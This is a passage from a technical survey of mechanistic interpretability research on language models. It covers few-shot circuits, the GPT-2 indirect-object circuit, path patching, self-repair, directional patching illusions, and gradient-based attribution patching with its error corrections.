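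More than one circuit may be sufficient for a task. On the capitals task, adding connections from earlier inputs to later inputs raised the parallel circuit's accuracy from 41% to 81%, while adding connections from earlier outputs to later inputs instead raised it to 82%. Bakalova and colleagues chose the connections between inputs because they create fewer possible paths and are easier to interpret. Their circuit is enough for most of the task, but the full model may use both kinds of connection.

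### What the connections carried

Cutting a connection by substituting random words removes everything the original words convey. To find out which part of that information matters, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values with ones from less corrupted prompts, while keeping the rest of the selected circuit in place.

They first replaced what the readout position received from the examples' outputs. Accuracy didn't fall when the replacements came from other valid examples that weren't in the prompt, such as Panama and Panama City. The connections therefore conveyed the task, and any information they carried about particular words didn't affect the answer. When the replacements paired the right types of words incorrectly, such as France with London, the model failed on four of the five tasks. It often gave another word of the right type, such as a different city.

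The exception was the person-to-sport task, where the circuit kept more than 90% of its accuracy even with wrong pairs, as long as the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. These two types of words were enough for the model to infer the task. This can explain why wrong labels in the examples sometimes do little harm. It also means an example could receive a high attribution score even if the model didn't use the connection between its input and output.

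The connections between examples mostly conveyed the type of word. In the capitals task, replacing earlier countries with random words reduced accuracy, but replacing them with other countries didn't. Information about countries affected the answer both through later examples and through the new input. Connections between outputs mainly conveyed that the outputs were capitals, and sometimes also the task. In the capitalization task with three examples, accuracy was 81% when the replacement outputs were still capitalized and 56% when they were random words.

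These results don't show whether the readout position favours examples that resemble the new input, as Cho and colleagues' third step requires. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing either the examples' keys or the readout position's query vector with those from a different prompt for the same task. If similarity between Germany and an example country had mattered, either change should have reduced accuracy. On capitals with 10 examples, accuracy was 80% before and 81% after either change. Accuracy did not clearly drop on the other tasks either.

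The difference may come from the tasks. In text classification, the correct label already appears in the prompt, so it helps to find an example of the same class and copy its label. In the capitals prompt, the answer, Berlin, doesn't appear. Every example there indicates the same task, and an example with a similar country isn't more useful than one with a different country. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* doesn't test tasks like the capitals one.

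### Verbs with the same form in both tenses

A single country and its capital can already suggest the task, so the model has little need to compare examples in these prompts. Bakalova and colleagues made the comparison more important by adding verbs such as "put" and "spread", whose present and past tenses are the same. Such verbs fit both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", so only some examples show which rule applies, as in the ambiguous prompts discussed earlier.

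With seven ambiguous verbs among ten examples, accuracy was:

| Connections kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (full model) | 95% |
| Parallel circuit | 56% |
| Parallel circuit plus neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs | 68% |
| All except those involving separators before the readout position | 85% |
| Extended circuit, including some separators | 89.9% |

The parallel circuit often copied the new verb, which is the answer the ambiguous examples suggest. Exchange between examples therefore mattered much more here than on the ordinary past-tense task. Separators also mattered more, although removing their connections had made little difference with ordinary verbs.

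The exchange could plausibly have helped in two ways. The ambiguous examples might pick up the past-tense task from the unambiguous ones, or the unambiguous examples might change in response to the ambiguous ones and gain more influence over the answer. To compare these explanations, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the readout position received from one group of examples with those from prompts in which the verbs were either all ambiguous or all unambiguous.

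| Examples replaced | Replacements from an all-ambiguous prompt | Replacements from an all-unambiguous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous examples | 90% | 94% |
| The three unambiguous examples | 2% | 46% |

Without replacements, the circuit's accuracy was 90%. If the circuit relied on past-tense information passing from the other examples to the ambiguous ones, taking the ambiguous examples' keys and values from a prompt without any unambiguous verbs should have reduced accuracy. This replacement had no effect, so the experiment rules out the first explanation as an important cause.

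The 46% result supports the second explanation. The replacements in that test still came from verbs that clearly show the past tense, but the model had processed those verbs without any ambiguous ones nearby. These replacements were much less effective at overriding the ambiguous examples. The change of prompt alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because replacements from other valid prompts did no harm on the ordinary task. An ambiguous example can therefore affect the answer by changing how the model represents a different example.

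This experiment replaced keys and values together, so it couldn't show whether the unambiguous examples received more attention or conveyed different information. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a follow-up from the same group, separated the two and measured the effect on the function vector, the combined output of the heads that carry the task to the readout position. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

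They took the queries and keys either from a run with exchange between examples or from a run without it, and did the same separately for the values. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy that the resulting function vector produces, where a describes the queries and keys, b describes the values, and 1 or 0 means with or without exchange. The credit for attention is then

φ = ½[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)].

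This is the Shapley value for two factors. The effect through attention was usually larger and more consistently helpful than the effect through the values, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. The function vector was close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples, which explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. One of the main effects of exchange between examples was to substantially change the weights in this sum.

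### From positions to individual heads

Each connection in Bakalova and colleagues' circuits combines all 208 attention heads in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers used gradients to estimate which heads mattered in the circuits with three examples. Heads that connected examples to each other were mostly in the lower half of the model, while heads that connected to the readout position were mostly in the middle and upper layers. The heads that contributed most to the function vector were largely in the second group. The researchers did not interpret individual heads or study the MLPs, which work within a position and so remained in place throughout the experiments.

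In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied individual heads in the same model on a simpler task. The prompts contain three-word patterns in which the third word repeats either the first or the second. Earlier work had found heads that represent the pattern, heads that apply it to the new words and heads that retrieve the answer. Wessel found that the model uses largely the same heads with 1 example as with 10, although their effects grew up to eightfold.

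With one example of the pattern that repeats the first word, Gemma-2 2B was right 17% of the time. Patching in these heads' outputs from a prompt with 10 examples raised this to 88%. Patching only the heads that retrieve the answer gave 67%, so part of the improvement may come from copying the answer itself. In a prompt with no examples, patching 16 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and the model answered the same two words differently depending on which pattern the patched outputs came from. These results support Wessel's conclusion that the examples mostly provide input to heads that can already carry out the rule. They don't show that the other heads are unnecessary, because those heads continued to run normally.

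Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested that more directly. They gave Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They found that heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into its label token. Heads in later layers then compare these classes with the class of the new sentence and copy the matching labels.

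In Qwen, swapping the labels changed the answer mainly through the label tokens' values. Changing a sentence's class while keeping its label affected the answer mainly through the label tokens' keys. This is causal evidence for the kind of match Cho and colleagues proposed, although Gao and Gao found it on a narrower set of tasks.

No single head was essential. Gao and Gao found that disabling any one head in Qwen lowered the logit difference between the two labels by at most 0.14. Disabling 20 of the heads that read the labels lowered it by 0.74, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

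They then kept a selected set of heads at the readout position and replaced the outputs of all the others with a reference value. When the reference was an average over ordinary text, the selected heads did no better than random ones or none at all, because that average was so far from the heads' normal output on these prompts that the later layers stopped working properly. With outputs from similar prompts as the reference, 79 heads preserved about 60% of the logit difference. A larger set of 189 heads produced a bigger logit difference than the full model, because the heads outside the set reduced it on balance. Such a circuit can do the task but doesn't exactly reproduce the model's behaviour. The test also left the label tokens unchanged, so it covered only how the model reads them, not how it builds them.

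The MLPs also carried part of the signal. In Qwen, changing the class of one sentence in an example affected the answer partly through 20 of the heads that read the labels. About 40% of these heads' effect passed through the MLPs in the last six layers, a quarter to a third passed through later attention heads, and the rest reached the logits directly. In Llama, blocking the routes through late MLPs and attention heads didn't reduce the effect. The experiments don't show what the MLPs do with the signal.

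## Backup heads and misleading directions in the indirect-object circuit

Most of the few-shot experiments identified important connections or sets of heads, but not what each head does. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted a fuller account of a simpler behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over many such sentences, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

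A simple rule for finding the answer is to identify the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out roughly this rule. Other researchers have since used the circuit to test their methods, and work on it has revealed several ways patching can mislead.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output affects everything that depends on that head, so the result combines many routes. To isolate one route, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only what one head (the sender) contributes to one later component (the receiver). Their corrupted prompts had three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so no name was the obvious answer. The method works as follows:

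1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted prompt, and hold all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs and normalization layers still respond to the change.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with that value at the receiver, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

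For example, the receiver could be the query vector of a head in layer 9. If the logit difference drops, the sender helps determine where that head attends. The tested route can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

### From the names to the final token

Wang and colleagues started at the output, found the heads that affect it directly, and then searched for the heads that affect those. The table lists the heads in the order the model computes them.

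| Group | Number of heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Record which word came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Do the same, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
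| Name movers | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Information about "Mary" reaches the final token in one step, through the name movers, which give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy whatever name they attend to. Information about "John" takes more steps. The model detects the repetition at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads move that information to the final token, where it changes the name movers' queries.

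The S-inhibition heads' outputs could include information about the repeated name itself, the position of its first occurrence, or both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For instance, changing the order of the names reverses the position information but keeps the repeated name the same.

| Information about position | Information about the name | Logit difference |
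|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 |
| Correct | Reversed | 1.77 |
| Reversed | Correct | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Position mattered more than the name itself. The heads mostly pass on where the first "John" appears, and an attribution map couldn't show this even if it gave both occurrences of "John" high scores.

The circuit also suggests that repeating the correct name, as well as the wrong one, would confuse the model. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

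### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages over corrupted prompts, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads alone produced the answer. Other heads had begun to promote the correct name, and the two negative name movers suppressed it less. One of those two even began to promote it. The eight backup name movers are the heads not already in the circuit that contributed most after the removal. Four of them behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others had less consistent patterns.

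Ablation therefore understated the name movers' importance. Path patching had found them because it holds the other heads fixed, so the backup heads couldn't respond. Ablation measures a head's total effect, while path patching measures its direct effect on the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit directly but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

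In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated a layer by replacing its output at the final token with its output on other prompts, then measured how later layers' direct effects changed. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer, and late MLPs that normally lower that answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

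Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda also observed the backup name movers copying names on ordinary text with all heads intact, so these heads do more than compensate for missing ones.

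### Repair without a repair mechanism

Part of the compensation comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which makes everything else in it count for more. If S′ is the new scale and D the change in the head's direct effect, then without any response from other components,

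change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the scale offsets almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

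Another part comes from components that counteract earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in the last MLP layer, but different ones mattered on different prompts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such couplings explain self-repair more generally. They asked four instruction-tuned models to judge true and false statements, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value (λ = 1) through a midpoint (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). For a later component r, they modelled the contribution to the verdict as a straight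 line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between, whereas a component that switches on only when another fails should produce a bend. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning that the component contributed more as the original signal weakened. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

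Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases opposition that was already present. But a component can have a negative slope without working against the answer in a normal run. For example, with own_r = 1 and γ_r = −1, the contribution is 0 at λ = 1 and rises to 1 at λ = 0, as expected of a backup head. The straight lines are better evidence against a sudden switch than for constant opposition. In the true-or-false task, normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation, perhaps because replacing an activation with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

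Rushing and Nanda expect self-repair to be less damaging to circuit searches than it sounds, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still be detectable even if repair hides much of their effect. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Patching a direction instead of a head

A head or layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations. Let v be a vector of length one, and let h_A and h_B be the activations in runs A and B. Patching from A into B along v gives

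h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v.

Patching along a direction v copies the activation's component along v from run A and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers train v until the patch changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

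Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. It turns a number x into the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The information passes through h₃. The value of h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| What we patch | Hidden state after patching | Output |
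|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch takes the difference of 4 in h₁ and adds half of it to h₁ and half to h₂. Since h₂ has a weight of 2, the output rises by 4. The patch has activated a normally dormant pathway, so the direction appears to carry the input's value even though patching h₁ and h₂ completely doesn't change the output.

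Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", which should make the model answer "John". At the final token, they trained one direction in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be important, and another in the residual stream just after it. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

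| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

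The MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on the rest of the model. These dimensions correspond to h₁. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on them. Patching the whole hidden layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

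The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. Removing its disconnected part, which the name movers' queries don't read, made little difference. So DAS can find a direction that the model uses, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that it has found one.

The same problem may explain why fact editing works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits to an MLP are often nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction, and that this intervention relies on the disconnected dimensions. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer where the fact isn't stored.

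### The reply and the remaining disagreement

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. In the small network, removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost even though h₃ is the real route.

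This figure depends on the vector's length, which is less than one. If we rescale the vector to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, more than the real route. The test therefore can't identify the real route in this network, where only one direction of the hidden state affects the output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 output dimensions.

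Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they took as a failure to find anything relevant. The logit difference can exaggerate small effects. For example, if only two names are possible and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that reducing the logit difference by nearly half is still substantial for a single component, since three such components together could change the answer.

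Another objection is that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not generalize. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which tested its direction on new names and sentence templates.

Both groups found that the MLP carries little information about the order of the names in ordinary runs, but they disagree about what the successful patch means. Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case would reveal latent causal structure in the network, not an illusion. That view is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the network can do, but a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs is the wrong explanation of how the names reach the answer.

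Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. In the small network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ change the output by 4, −4 and 4, which add up to 4, the effect of patching the whole state. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state has an effect of the opposite sign.

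Training can favour such directions. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with a common DAS objective moved the output three times as far as patching the whole final state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that the target was the effect of patching the whole state, most of the excess disappeared across a range of models. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%), so part of its effect may come from the training objective.

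The comparison would show that the MLP direction in GPT-2 is misleading, since patching the whole hidden layer had the opposite effect. It would miss the misleading direction in the small network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim to settle whether such effects are illusions.

### Other circuits for the same behaviour

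Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26 heads were sufficient by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages over corrupted prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, was off by only 0.1. By this measure of faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be better.

They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. If the model has a backup that the circuit lacks, the results should differ. The 13-head circuit failed this test even when the removed heads were chosen at random. The 26-head circuit did well when random heads or whole groups were removed, but Wang and colleagues also searched for the worst case and found sets whose removal left a gap between the circuit and the model of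 up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated the test, varying whether to replace a head's whole output or only its connections outside the circuit, and whether to use an average or the activation from a single corrupted prompt. Using a single corrupted prompt generally gave lower scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. As with Gao and Gao's 189 heads, a circuit can exceed 100% by leaving out components that oppose the right answer. If Wang and colleagues had chosen another method, they might have included different connections and inferred a different algorithm.

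A circuit can match a network's behaviour perfectly without being the only explanation of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found cases in which several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. It also found that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and that the same algorithm could match several parts of a network equally well. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in language models.

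Automated searches add a statistical problem. Many studies use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by a gradient at the receiving component. Like IG at the input, it averages this gradient over several (usually five) blends of the clean and corrupted inputs to avoid saturation. Like a token swap, it needs a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

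*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined how stable these circuits are. A connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt even under exact patching, so EAP-IG's approximation isn't the only source of variation. Averaging over a limited number of prompts doesn't remove all of this variation, and the cutoff for including a connection can magnify what remains. With a cutoff of 0.050, for example, a connection that scores 0.051 on one sample and 0.049 on the next drops out of the circuit. The study tested exact patching only in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task and one other. It also counted all connections equally, so the most important ones may be more stable than the circuit as a whole.

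Changes in the method matter as well as changes in the prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes searches in GPT-2 small that used different but defensible objectives, ablation methods, corrupted prompts and other settings. Among circuits of the same size, the instability score was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits, so the searches did find something real. But the circuits' functions hardly agreed more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 0 means chance agreement. These results come from one model and one task.

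Some of the variation may reflect real differences between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. A circuit found on a mixture of templates may not describe how the model handles any one of them. The study also compared EAP-IG with a new method, CEAP, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Across new prompt samples from the same distribution, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with comparable faithfulness.

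### Benchmarks for finding circuits

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models. Attribution methods and mask optimization, which learns which components to keep, performed best. In a later competition based on this benchmark, participants submitted either several circuits of different sizes or a score for each component, and the organizers combined the faithfulness results across sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

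These rankings are useful for choosing a method, but they can't show which circuit is correct when several are equally faithful. They also measure only whether a method finds the right components, not whether anyone can explain what those components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which AI agents have to explain the parts of a circuit and how those parts work together.

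## Estimating patching effects with gradients in large models

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so researchers can patch each one on many prompts. This quickly becomes infeasible with larger models and smaller components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It has about 2.6 million MLP neurons, and each has a separate activation at every position. A prompt of 1,024 tokens therefore has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one takes a separate run of the model. At 100 runs per second, patching them all would take about ten months for a single pair of prompts.

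Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Some of the estimates are badly wrong, and much of the research on the method is about finding and correcting these errors without patching everything.

### One gradient for every component

Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a in the clean run. Everything after the component responds normally. Patching replaces a with its value a′ from the corrupted run, so the true effect is

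Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

For a small change, the gradient ∇M(a) tells us how much the output will move:

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

Subtracting M(a) from both sides gives the attribution patching estimate:

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

If a neuron's activation changes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass through the clean run gives all the gradients. Each component then needs only a multiplication. Gradients from the clean run estimate the effect of noising, while estimating the effect of denoising requires gradients from the corrupted run.

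The gradient at a may not hold all the way to a′. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the line between them:

Δ = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + α(a′ − a)) dα.

By completeness, integrated gradients gives a component's patching effect exactly if only that component's activation changes along the path. But each component then needs its own path and several gradient computations, while patching it directly gives the exact effect in one forward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead uses EAP-IG, which changes all components together along one shared path and scores them using gradients at the same few points.

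Because the shared path changes activations together, an activation's IG score can differ from the effect of patching it alone. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, *a* × *b*, and both go from 0 to 1. Patching *a* alone has no effect because *b* is still 0. On the shared path, *b* rises too, and IG assigns a score of 0.5 to *a*.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank components by the size of the estimated effect, then test the highest-ranked ones with actual activation patching. An overestimate wastes one patching run, but a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero may never be checked. They found two common causes of these false negatives.

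Saturated attention is one source of error in attribution patching. In the two-token attention head used earlier to illustrate IG, lowering the answer token's match score from 8 to 0 reduced the output by 5.00, but the gradient predicted a drop of only 0.027. Attribution patching similarly underestimates the effect of replacing the query or key used to compute that score.

The remedy is to recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use gradients only for what comes after it. In the example, the answer token's weight falls from 0.99966 to 0.5. The gradient with respect to this weight is the token's value, 10, so the estimated drop is 5.00. This estimate is exact because the rest of the example is linear, which isn't true of a full model.

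Keys take a little more work because one key affects every later position. But replacing a key changes only one score per query, and the other attention weights keep their proportions to each other, so the new weights are easy to calculate. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but overstates the indirect one by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

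To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. They call this GradDrop. With L layers, a component's score on one pair of prompts is

score = (1/(L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|, with the sum running over all L layers.

Suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The score is 1.22/23, or about 0.053. This is only half the true effect but five times the original estimate, which may be enough to get the component checked.

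Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons in Pythia-12B whose rankings improved greatly with GradDrop. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. This fits the explanation that their direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

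They tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many forward passes it took to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching components in random order, and it also beat methods that patch groups of components at once. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

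The tests measured whether the method ranked components correctly, not whether it estimated the sizes of their effects accurately. On the indirect-object task, the improved method, AtP\*, was notably worse at estimating the effects of denoising than those of noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Checking for missed components

Even with both remedies, some important components could have low estimates. Kramár and colleagues therefore set aside the highest-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. If these averages are 0.30 and 0.28, the component's effect is about 0.02. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect the screen could have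 missed, for example at 99% confidence.

Patching random subsets takes much less compute than patching every component separately because each run provides information about all of them. It assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up. If two components can replace each other, neither has an effect alone, and a subset that includes each component with 1% probability contains both only once in 10,000 draws. The check can rule out a large individual effect, but it would probably miss a pair like this.

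### Estimating the error from curvature

Attribution patching treats the output as a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate how much it bends. With δ = a′ − a, the true effect is

Δ = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient changes. Φ is the remaining error. For example, let M(a) = a² and let a change from 1 to 3. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the attribution patching estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 8. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which equals the difference. In general, the size of Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how quickly the second derivatives change along the path.

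For an activation of 4,096 numbers, H has nearly 17 million entries, but the correction requires only the product Hδ. Software can compute this by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ and differentiating the result. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this took almost three times as long as attribution patching.

They also use the second-order term as a warning sign. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

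R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|.

A score of 1, as in the a² example, means the correction is as large as the estimate. One head in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the warning threshold of 0.3.

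In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms. The score also can't save much computation by itself, because once it has been calculated, the correction is known and only has to be added. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads in GPT-2 small gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation, but this appears to leave out the computation needed to score all the heads. Flagging is more useful if the next step takes more computation than adding the correction.

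### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and that earlier remedies fall short because they only deal with nonlinearity at the component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's output was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%.

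This comparison is less decisive than it looks. If a neuron has input z and output f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′ × f″(z) + M″ × f′(z)²,

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The local curvature f″(z) is multiplied by M′, which varies from neuron to neuron. So f″(z) alone could be a poor predictor even if the activation function caused most of the error.

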